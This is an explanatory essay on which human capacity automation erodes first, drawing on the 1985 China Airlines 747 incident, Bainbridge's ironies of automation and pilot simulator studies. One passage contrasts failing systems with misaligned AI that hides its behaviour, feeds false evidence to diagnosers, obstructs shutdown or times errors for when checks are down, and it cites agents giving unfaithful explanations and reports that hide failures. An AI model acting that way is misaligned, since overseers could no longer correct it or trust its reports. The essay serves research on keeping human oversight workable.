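# Noticing, diagnosing and executing: which ability automation erodes first, and which matters most when people take back control

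## Three capacities needed to take back control

Automated systems fly airliners, run power stations, write and check software, and help doctors read medical images. In most cases, a person is supposed to step in when the system fails or does something its operators did not intend. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried for decades that automation weakens the abilities this person will need. They disagree about which ability weakens first. The answer affects what pilots, doctors, programmers and supervisors of AI systems should practise, since none has time to practise everything.

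### A takeover at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight recorder and the crew's statements to reconstruct what happened next in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). About a minute and a half later, the engine lost power, and the three working engines pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot flying by hand would have corrected with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left. It turned the wheel 6 to 10 degrees at first and almost 23 degrees by the end, when even that no longer kept the wings level. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. He did not have his hands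 on the wheel and did not regularly check its position.

Three minutes and forty seconds after the trouble began, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had banked more than 45 degrees. It kept rolling and dived into cloud. All three attitude indicators, which show how an aircraft is tilted, gave the same reading, but the crew wrongly concluded that they had broken. The flight engineer also wrongly decided that the other three engines had failed. The captain began to regain control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

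To take back control, this crew needed three capacities. *Noticing* is recognising that the automated system needs intervention, before knowing why. The captain knew almost at once that an engine was in trouble, but he missed that the autopilot was reaching the limit of its ability to compensate. *Diagnosing* is working out what has gone wrong, well enough to choose a response. The crew had to connect the failure of an outer engine with the fact that the autopilot did not control the rudder, and later, in the dive, to believe the attitude indicators. *Executing* is doing the system's work by hand, or taking the steps that stop it. Here that meant disconnecting the autopilot, trimming the rudder and levelling the wings.

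The three capacities are hard to separate in a real emergency. The NTSB concluded that the captain's control movements in the cloud probably made matters worse, yet he recovered the aircraft once he could see outside. He seems to have had trouble executing largely because he did not know which way up he was.

### Bainbridge's irony

Two years before the accident, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that once a machine controls a plant, the operator still has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual control skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

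She further divided cognitive skill into long-term knowledge and what she called working storage. Long-term knowledge is knowledge of how the process behaves, which an operator can use to work out a new strategy for an unusual situation. People retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and in her view they acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Working storage is what the operator currently has in mind about the state of the plant. It consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time.

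Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, even though it looks like the easy part of the job. Attention fades when almost nothing happens. The operator also has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which may require special training. Owners often install the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, who then cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. An automatic controller can also "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. The NTSB similarly wrote that the autopilot on Flight 006 had "masked" the approaching loss of control.

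Bainbridge's central irony follows from how designers divide the work. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. But operators built their manual and cognitive skills by running the process on ordinary days, and automation now does that routine work. The operator is left with a task that is, in her words, "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". The damage can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

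*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that human skill can erode even without careless management. It models an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors, and which foresees that unused skill will fade. The argument depends on the condition ∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0, where *m* is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* is human skill and *G* is the checker's precision. This means that the better the checker, the fewer extra errors an additional unit of human skill prevents. An organisation that weighs costs against errors will then pay for less practice as its checker improves. In a worked example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first breaks down. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.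 These numbers come from assumed parameters, and no one has measured them in a workplace. The result also requires human skill to be of some use while the checker is running. If people mattered only during breakdowns, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They argue that agents make the irony sharper because the user has to approve actions, follow a long plan and judge the results, all at a speed the agent sets.

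### The four-stage model

Another widely used scheme divides up the task instead of the operator's abilities. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four stages:

- information acquisition, or gathering and filtering data
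- information analysis, or combining the data into an assessment
- action selection, or deciding what to do
- action implementation, or doing it

A hospital system might sound an alert at an abnormal reading, combine several readings into a likely diagnosis, recommend a drug, or run the pump that delivers it. Designers can automate each of these stages to a different level, so a machine might diagnose entirely on its own but leave the treatment to a doctor. Researchers say the *degree of automation* is higher when the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

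Part of this fits Bainbridge's division well. Information analysis corresponds to diagnosing, and action implementation to executing and to her manual control skill. Action selection falls between diagnosing and executing. Bainbridge treats choosing a strategy as cognitive work that depends on long-term knowledge. The definition of diagnosing above follows her in requiring an understanding good enough to choose a response.

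Noticing fits the four stages badly, although it resembles information acquisition. The stages describe the work itself, such as flying the aircraft or treating the patient, not watching the machine that does the work. The autopilot on Flight 006 performed all four stages to keep the wings level: it sensed the roll, computed the error, chose a correction and moved the control surfaces. Someone also had to notice that the autopilot was nearing its limit, a separate task that required gathering and assessing data about the autopilot itself. Bainbridge's scheme includes this task under monitoring.

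The model also leaves out memory. It describes who does what at a given moment, and includes neither working storage nor knowledge built over years. It still suggests the hypothesis that people will lose whichever capacity belongs to the stage the machine has taken over. Experiments would be needed to measure how fast they lose it.

### Lapse, decay and skills never acquired

"Losing an ability" can mean several things, and arguments about automation often slide between them.

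The quickest loss comes from a lapse in attention. When a person's attention wanders or fixes on the wrong thing, they lose *situation awareness*, the current picture of what the system is doing, what it means and what comes next. This is close to Bainbridge's working storage, and a person can lose it within minutes even if their skills are intact. On Flight 006, for example, the captain had some 15,500 flying hours and had passed a simulator check three months earlier. The NTSB blamed distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot.

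Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, is slower, taking weeks to years. Writers on medicine call it deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a work on medical training, describes it as the most visible kind of harm to skill, because earlier assessments show what the person used to be able to do. It also describes it as the simplest to remedy in principle, by restoring the practice that the machine displaced.

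Other people never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with distinguishing this "never-skilling" from deskilling, and both from "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns a machine's errors as sound practice. Bainbridge feared never-skilling for later generations of plant operators, and Mitchell and colleagues fear it for people who use agents to do work they have not yet learned. It is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier score to compare with.

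A single event may not show which of these has occurred. China Airlines did not train its 747 pilots to recover from unusual attitudes such as a steep dive in a bank, and the major American carriers generally didn't either. The captain had served in the air force, but had done no aerobatic flying since his training there. His trouble in the cloud may therefore have come partly from a skill that had faded or that he had never properly learned, although the NTSB did not list this among the causes. Gan and Gan point to another source of confusion. A reviewer who still has the skill may follow the machine's advice against other evidence or without looking at any. This habit, called *automation bias*, leads to the same missed errors as a decayed skill.

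The order in which people lose these capacities can differ between cases. During a lapse, a person can lose track of the situation without losing any manual skill. When skills decay, the order depends on how quickly each one fades without practice and which ones the remaining work still exercises. For someone who never learned the job, it depends on what the training left out. Two researchers who disagree about which capacity goes first may therefore both be right, if one studied an hour of monitoring and the other studied a decade.

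### Noticing what, and in what kind of system

Noticing can also refer to problems in the work or faults in the automation. A doctor may fail to notice a tumour, or may fail to notice that the software which marks tumours is failing. Gan and Gan discuss an observational study of colonoscopies in clinics that introduced AI assistance. Before the introduction, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of those done without AI. If the drop reflects a loss of skill rather than a change in patients or effort, the doctors became worse at noticing problems in the work. We can't infer from this whether they would have noticed that the AI was missing growths.

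A person can do either kind of noticing without the other. Code can compile even when the automated scanner has failed to analyse it, so a programmer may find a bug without learning that the scanner is down. Another may see that the scanner is down but be unable to find the bug. The captain of Flight 006 noticed the problem with the engine but missed the one with the autopilot. Still, the first kind often leads to the second, because a reviewer who finds a serious bug in code that passed an automated check has a reason to doubt the check.

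Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have rarely defined the term, and that this has caused confusion about which events can fairly test theories of how people respond. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) distinguishes automation that fails from automation that "performs as designed" and still ends in a safety event. Flight 006 belongs in the second group, since nothing in the autopilot broke.

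Here both groups count as *failing systems*: they break, err or reach their limits without having aims that conflict with their operators' aims. A *misaligned system* pursues aims its operators did not intend, and it may hide this or resist correction. The difference affects all three capacities. The autopilot masked the danger as a side effect of doing its job, and it stopped controlling the aircraft when the captain disconnected it. A misaligned system might conceal its behaviour because concealment serves its aims, give false evidence to the person diagnosing it, and obstruct attempts to stop it. Gan and Gan raise the possibility of errors timed for moments when the usual checks are down. The two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart from outside. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave explanations that did not match what had driven their actions, or reports that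 concealed failures, and either kind of system could produce such output. Nearly all the evidence on takeovers concerns failing systems, so applying it to misaligned ones requires further argument.

Bainbridge gave reasons to worry about monitoring, cognitive skill and manual skill, but did not rank them. Later researchers have tried to, and they disagree about which capacity automation erodes first and which matters most when someone has to take over. The two answers may differ, because an ability can fade early yet seldom decide the outcome.

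## The view that manual skill is lost first

An autopilot or a process controller does almost all the manual work, while people are still expected to watch and think. If people lose the abilities they stop using, manual skill should go first. In Bainbridge's account, this loss is more serious than it sounds because operators whose manual skill declines also become worse at diagnosing.

### How a rusty operator makes a process swing

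Bainbridge drew on studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and brought the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, whereas with inexperienced operators it swung above and below the target. She argued that disuse can turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. Disuse most affects *gain* (the size of the correction for a given error) and timing.

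Suppose a tank is at 70°C and should be at 80°C. Each notch on the steam valve adds one degree, but the change reaches the gauge only two minutes later. A practised operator opens the valve ten notches and waits. Another operator has lost the feel for the delay and corrects whatever error the gauge shows each minute:

| Minute | Gauge | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70°C | opens ten notches |
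| 1 | 70°C | opens ten more, since nothing seems to have happened |
| 2 | 80°C | leaves the valve alone |
| 3 | 90°C | closes ten notches |
| 4 | 90°C | closes ten more |
| 5 | 80°C | leaves the valve alone |
| 6 | 70°C | starts again |

The swing never dies out, although each correction would have been exactly right if the valve acted at once. Errors of gain, meaning corrections of the wrong size, can also cause swings. Let *k* be the operator's correction divided by the correct one. If the operator waits for each effect before acting again, every correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 1.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes −5, then 2.5, so the swings shrink, but they grow if *k* is above 2.

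At minute 3 the tank is ten degrees too hot. Either the operator added too much steam or the valve is letting through more than it should. To tell which, the operator must know from practice how opening the valve ten notches affects the temperature, and how soon. A rusty operator lacks this knowledge, and has probably taken over because something in the plant seemed wrong. Bainbridge added that operators who have to correct their own bad corrections have extra work at a time when they should have less to do than usual.

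*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) opens with the case of an Airbus A321 approaching Nottingham East Midlands airport. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand. They had not selected the approach mode, so the guidance display did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They noticed this and had enough distance left to correct it. But the aircraft then oscillated around the approach path, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found that the aircraft had been fully serviceable, and they named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

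### Ten minutes away from the controls

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, examined how different ways of sharing a task with a computer affect people when the computer fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for those that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

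The experimenters split the task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then compared ten ways of dividing these functions:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | person | person | person | person |
| 2. Action support | both | person | person | both |
| 3. Batch processing | both | person | person | computer |
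| 4. Shared control | both | both | person | both |
| 5. Decision support | both | both | person | computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | both | both | both | computer |
| 7. Rigid system | both | computer | person | computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | both | both | computer | computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | both | computer | computer | computer |
| 10. Full automation | computer | computer | computer | computer |

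Each trial lasted ten minutes. In some trials the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to do everything by hand for one minute.

While the automation worked, students handled the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped only with monitoring and implementing. When it failed, having been taken out of implementing made it harder for them to recover. The 1997 paper singles out levels 3 and 8, at which boxes were queued in advance for the computer to process. Students who had been working at these levels took longer to regain control and then handled fewer boxes.

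One detail favours the manual-skill view. In separate trials, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students about the state of the task. The students' understanding at level 8 was among the best of any level, but their recovery was among the worst, so understanding the task did not make up for having stopped doing it.

But ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to clear boxes from a screen. Kaber and Endsley blamed attention, saying that students who were planning future moves had stopped watching what was currently happening. Levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 also handed implementing to the computer, but the paper does not list them among the worst, which fits an explanation based on attention better than one based on lost skill. The experiment is evidence that people perform worse at takeover after giving up execution, but it can't show that skill decays.

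### What airline pilots lose

The best evidence of decay over weeks and months comes from pilots. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline in a simulator. Each flew an approach by hand in cloud, with one engine shut down and no automatic throttle or guidance display, and then had to abandon the landing and climb away. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial experience, but total hours did not predict any measure of how well they flew.

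The pilots had hand-flown between 0 and 10 approaches in the previous month, and those who had flown more kept their speed steadier. After adjusting for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in airspeed was *r* = −0.44 in the 46 cases analysed, which corresponds to about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Those who had flown more of these approaches also put less energy into the controls, as Bainbridge's account of gain would predict. Ebbatson calculated more than 70 measures and found twelve correlations, all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce three or four at the threshold used.

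The correlation does not prove that practice improved the pilots' flying. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, and Ebbatson acknowledges that pilots' attitudes affect how much they practise.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided some of this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. They randomly selected 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, reports that the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and had averaged 16 or 17 landings in the previous 30 days, while the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340 and had averaged two to four. All the pilots hand-flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud.

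Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Between 1,000 and 270 feet above the ground, the long-haul pilots strayed roughly twice as far from the ideal path as the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school, and rank and age had only minor effects. The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more. Fleet had a partial η² of 0.28 for sideways (roll) movements and 0.20 for nose-up and nose-down (pitch) ones. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Rank had a partial η² of 0.04 for roll and no detectable effect on pitch.

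*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared the two extremes and found larger differences. It tested 27 long-haul captains with about 15,000 flying hours each and 30 short-haul first officers with about 3,400. Seven captains (25.9 percent) and two first officers (6.7 percent) went outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences. Average accuracy also differed greatly, with effect sizes of *r* = 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically. Choosing extreme groups inflates such figures, and some of these pilots were probably among the 126, so the two results should not be counted as independent.

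The main weakness is that each fleet flew its own aircraft. An A340 is more than four times as heavy as an A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licensing limits are the same for both, but Haslbeck and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the effects of practice and aircraft type on stick movements.

The long-haul pilots' errors also don't quite match the swinging tank. The 2018 analysis distinguished pilots who kept correcting, and so wove around the ideal path, from pilots who flew smoothly but slightly off it. Long-haul pilots stayed off to one side in 46.8 percent of cases, compared with 34.8 percent for short-haul pilots, and the pilots who kept correcting were usually more accurate. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that pilots short of practice may accept some error to save effort. If so, rustiness often shows up as tolerated error, which an observer might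 not recognise as a loss of control.

Two other studies give weaker support for this view. In *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006), an instructor rated 110 experienced pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Those more inclined to use automated modes had weaker manual skills, but they also scanned their instruments less effectively, which is closer to noticing. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled. They were tested only once, so the results cannot show that they had once flown better. By contrast, 77 percent of the pilots Ebbatson tested thought their manual flying had got worse.

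### What regulators advise

Aviation authorities treat the decline in manual flying skills as real. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews their guidance. In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended manual flying exercises in every pilot's recurrent training, and some hand-flying on ordinary flights where conditions allow. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration went further, advising airlines to allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Training in preventing and recovering from unusual attitudes has been mandatory since 2019.

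Leonidov found, however, that the rules do not require manual practice more often than the annual proficiency check. A year is a long gap if differences in a single month's practice matter as much as Ebbatson's results suggest. A pilot could prepare for the check, pass it and be rusty for most of the year. The rules also don't consistently require manual flying to be tested separately from skill in managing the automation.

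### The argument from generations

The argument from generations concerns people who may never have had the skill, unlike rusty pilots, who can practise again. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, and Ebbatson extends this worry to airlines. In a 1985 survey by Renwick Curry, 87 percent of pilots who had recently moved to the highly automated Boeing 767 said they tried to fly by hand as much as possible on every trip. They had years of manual flying experience and were confident enough to switch the automation off. Many younger pilots start out on regional aircraft that are already highly automated. They have less experience and therefore less confidence, so they practise less and never become confident. Airlines that monitor flight data may discourage them further, since a clumsy manual approach can lead to questions.

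Ebbatson's own measurements support only part of this argument. Hours spent in older, less automated airliners made no difference to how accurately pilots held their path or speed. Pilots with more of those hours did use the controls more calmly in the climb after the abandoned landing, when the remaining engine pushes the aircraft hard to one side. An early foundation seems to help a little, but does not replace recent practice. Ebbatson concludes that the pilots of the 1980s probably stayed sharp because they kept flying by hand, rather than simply relying on old skills.

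The study also could not test the most worrying case, people who never learn the manual task, because all airline pilots learn to fly by hand in their initial training.

### Do well-learned movements fade?

The main objection to this view is that people rarely forget well-learned movements. Leonidov cites 1970s research in which pilots with good motor skills for instrument flying kept those skills through breaks from flying, while their memory for procedures and their spatial awareness declined within months. In a later Boeing 747 simulator experiment, pilots' hand-eye skills were also mostly intact. If this pattern is general, manual skill is lost last.

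Defenders of this view can reply that such resistance protects only people who once mastered the skill. That is sound, but they then have to concede that today's experts may lose their mental skills before their manual ones, and their claim shifts from skills that decay to skills that the next generation never acquires.

A better reply is that the two sides judge manual skill by different standards. Manual flying survives by the standard of licensing. In the 2014 comparison, 48 of the 57 pilots stayed within licensing limits, and none of Ebbatson's pilots failed the licence check they took just before the experiment. The studies that found erosion measured finer details of control, such as the steadiness of the airspeed and the size of each stick movement, which are the refinements Bainbridge said would suffer. Pilots can lose some of this precision and still be able to land. Whether the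 loss matters depends on how much margin for error they have in an emergency.

Still, neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck and Hoermann set out to compare manual flying with the same pilots' ability to diagnose a fault. Their results are good evidence that manual skill fades without practice, but they can't show that it fades first.

### When manual work is mostly mental

Programmers and supply planners also have to do the work themselves when automation stops, but their work is nothing like moving a control stick, and none of these experiments tested them. How far the results apply to them depends on how much the mechanism behind the skill loss involves physical movement.

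Supply planning has the same kind of delay. Suppose a planner sees low stock and places an order, then orders again the next day because stock is still low, forgetting that the first delivery is on its way. The warehouse will swing between too little and too much stock, as the tank did. Planners prevent this by knowing how much is already coming and when it will arrive, so their version of gain and timing is entirely mental.

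Taking over is usually easier with code, because a program under development doesn't change while the programmer thinks. If a test fails after someone takes over from an AI agent, they can undo their own edit and run the test again to learn whether the agent had left the fault behind, which the operator at the tank cannot do. When the software is running a live service and the effects of a change appear late, the programmer can again confuse their own mistakes with the system's. Someone who only has to stop an agent, for example by cutting off its access, may need no fine control at all.

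Manual flying also depends on mental skill. In Ebbatson's interviews, expert pilots described predicting what the aircraft would do next, which left them free to attend to other things. Pilots who are out of practice may control their speed less steadily because they predict less well, which leaves them less attention for airspeed. If so, the simulator results partly reflect mental skill and are more relevant to planning and programming than they first seem.

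The research Ebbatson cites suggests that cognitive skills fade faster than motor skills. Writing code is a cognitive skill, so a programmer might lose it sooner than a pilot loses the feel of the controls, and might lose the ability to work out why code fails at the same time. That would make it harder to tell, in programming, whether executing or diagnosing is lost first.

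## The view that diagnosis is lost first

Other researchers accept that manual skills get rusty but think mental skills decline sooner and more seriously. In their view, someone who takes over from a machine will usually be able to work the controls but may not understand what has gone wrong.

There are good reasons to expect diagnosis to be lost first. Someone who has made a movement thousands of times can make it again without trying to remember how. Diagnosing a fault, however, requires recalling how the system behaves, and Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often. Faults are also rare. A pilot can practise hand-flying by switching off the autopilot on a clear day, but airlines do not disable altimeters in flight so that crews can practise diagnosing the fault.

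### Four months without flying

In the classic experiment, *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without flying. Participants had forgotten enough of the set procedures to matter in practice, but they still controlled the aircraft well, with some statistically significant declines that were too small to matter in practice.

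As Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the 1971 team concluded from this that pilots need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they learned them. US rules follow the same pattern. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers under the rules for clear weather, but after six months they can no longer fly under the more mentally demanding rules for instrument flight.

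Remembering the next step of a procedure counts here as part of executing, however, so the forgotten procedures are not quite evidence about diagnosing. Mengelkoch and colleagues showed most clearly that one part of executing outlasts another. Their result supports the diagnosis view only if knowledge of how a system behaves fades in the same way as memory for a sequence of steps. That is plausible, since people have to recall both, but it needs separate evidence.

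### Sixteen pilots without their usual help

Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether years of cockpit automation have the same effect as months of not flying. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, each for about five hours in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out routine orders, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions as a real colleague would.

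The pilots flew with three levels of help. With full automation, the autopilot and automatic throttle followed a programmed route. In another condition, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In the most demanding condition, they flew using the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director. Only two of the 16 said they practised this kind of flying even sometimes.

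They still did it fairly well. When flying an arrival on basic instruments, the pilots went off course in one of 48 assignments. On the approach, one of the 16 pilots strayed too far to the side and two strayed too far above or below the path. Neither the amount of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference in these two phases. The climb after an abandoned landing was the exception. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots missed their speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table identify the two conditions in opposite ways, so we can't tell from this result whether pilots struggled more without the flight director.

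These findings are compatible with Ebbatson's finer measurements, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as missing an altitude by more than 300 feet. They still described the pilots' manual skills as a little rusty.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer. Pilots load this computer with the whole route before departure, and it then guides the aircraft from point to point. Without it, they used an older system of radio beacons, which requires them to track the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each point. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly on these beacons, but none still practised with them.

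The 16 pilots remembered how to work the equipment. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. But seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, four failed to set the final approach course and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude on the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The serious mistakes happened when pilots no longer consulted the chart, checked their position or worked out what came next.

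The computer does the navigating, so pilots who navigate badly without it are failing at executing, even though the work is almost entirely mental. The navigation results therefore support the claim that mental skills are weaker than hand-eye skills, which is broader than the claim about diagnosis.

### Three faults and no warnings

The 747-400 has an alerting system that monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends a response to many of them, so it does some of the noticing and diagnosing that pilots once did. Casner and colleagues disabled its warnings of instrument failures without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude and skewed the pilot's heading indicator, but other instruments in the cockpit still gave the correct altitude and heading. They also blocked the air-pressure system that measures speed,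 which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| What followed | 75% left their assigned altitude | 38% left their assigned heading | 94% came close to a stall |

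The 16 pilots faced three faults each. They said that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases and reached a diagnosis in 37. The alerting system normally helps with both noticing and diagnosing, so both should have suffered if people simply lost whatever abilities a machine had taken over, but noticing looked almost perfect.

The best evidence for this view is the heading indicator fault. Fifteen pilots remarked on the problem, but only nine worked out what it was, although they could have compared the faulty indicator with a working one. Werfelman's (2015) summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Use It or Lose It*, calls this the easiest of the three faults to diagnose, but judging by the figures, it was the hardest.

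When the altimeter was faulty, many pilots diagnosed the problem too late or failed to act on the diagnosis. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, which set off an alert. These twelve included all five pilots who did not cross-check the other altimeters and seven of the eleven who did.

The airspeed fault is an even clearer example of how little a pilot's final diagnosis can show. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, and fifteen flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, while the others did so between four and 13 times. The results do not show whether these pilots were slow to diagnose the fault or executed their response to the warning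 poorly.

Seven pilots said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes, but they handled the faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots would learn to recognise those without getting better at diagnosing unfamiliar ones.

### Weakness or decay?

Casner and colleagues concluded that the ability to sort out such faults is vulnerable to forgetting. But they tested each pilot only once, had no earlier scores for comparison, and did not test a group who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft. Their results show that the pilots were weak at diagnosing, but not whether this ability had declined or how fast. Three of the 16 pilots did not report considerable early training with puzzling instrument readings, so some may never have had the skill.

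The gap between noticing and diagnosing could also exist without any loss of skill. People must notice that something is wrong before they can diagnose it, so in any group the share who diagnose a fault will normally be no higher than the share who notice it. If newly trained pilots noticed every fault and diagnosed 77 percent of them, the 37 diagnoses in 48 cases would mean that these experienced pilots had lost nothing. The result also depended heavily on which faults the experimenters chose, since the share of pilots who reached a diagnosis ranged from 56 to 94 percent across faults.

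Noticing may also have looked better than it is on an ordinary flight. These pilots knew that researchers were watching, and simulator sessions usually include something going wrong. The faulty readings were also on instruments that they were using to fly. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, suggests that noticing is poorer on real flights. It draws on work by Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving (close to noticing), understanding (close to diagnosing) and projecting ahead. In 12 of the 14 accidents that Gawron lists from Endsley's analysis, someone failed to perceive something, and in seven someone failed to understand something. In 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992, the most common error was a failure to monitor, usually because another task had distracted the pilot.

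Those records can't show which ability is lost first either. Air traffic controllers made some of the errors, and several accidents, such as one caused by ice on take-off, had little to do with automation. People who never notice a problem also can't misdiagnose it, so accident records tend to understate how badly people diagnose. But the records give a reason to doubt that pilots notice 47 problems out of 48 when nobody is testing them.

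In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared groups of pilots by time away from flying rather than by exposure to automation. They asked 24 pilots to fly a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. They analysed what the pilots said as they worked, along with video and flight data.

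Collecting information, integrating it and estimating seemed more likely to fade than predicting, planning and communicating. This partly supports the view that diagnosis is lost first, because a person has to collect and integrate information to work out what has gone wrong. The researchers also judged that pilots were more likely to forget how the flight management computer and autopilot work and interact than to forget the basic principles of flight controls and engines. Anyone diagnosing the automation itself needs that knowledge, as the crew of Flight 006 did.

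Other results fit the view less well. Bainbridge thought that an operator's picture of a plant consisted largely of predictions and decisions, and predicting and deciding were among the skills that seemed to last. Half of all the pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop an aircraft flies while it waits, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Some may have lost the skill while still flying regularly, because of automation or something else, and others may never have learned it properly. With only eight pilots in each group, the study is too small to distinguish these possibilities.

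### Minds that wander

Casner and colleagues had another reason to connect weak mental skills with automation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something else. With full automation, they were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time. This fell to 11.7 percent when they steered by the flight director and to 6.9 percent when they used only the basic instruments.

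Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often during the airspeed fault (*r* = 0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with course, altitude or speed errors in hand-flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots have stopped following the flight while the computer navigates, and that thinking about something else makes them lose the mental skills that other pilots keep practising by using the free time to think ahead.

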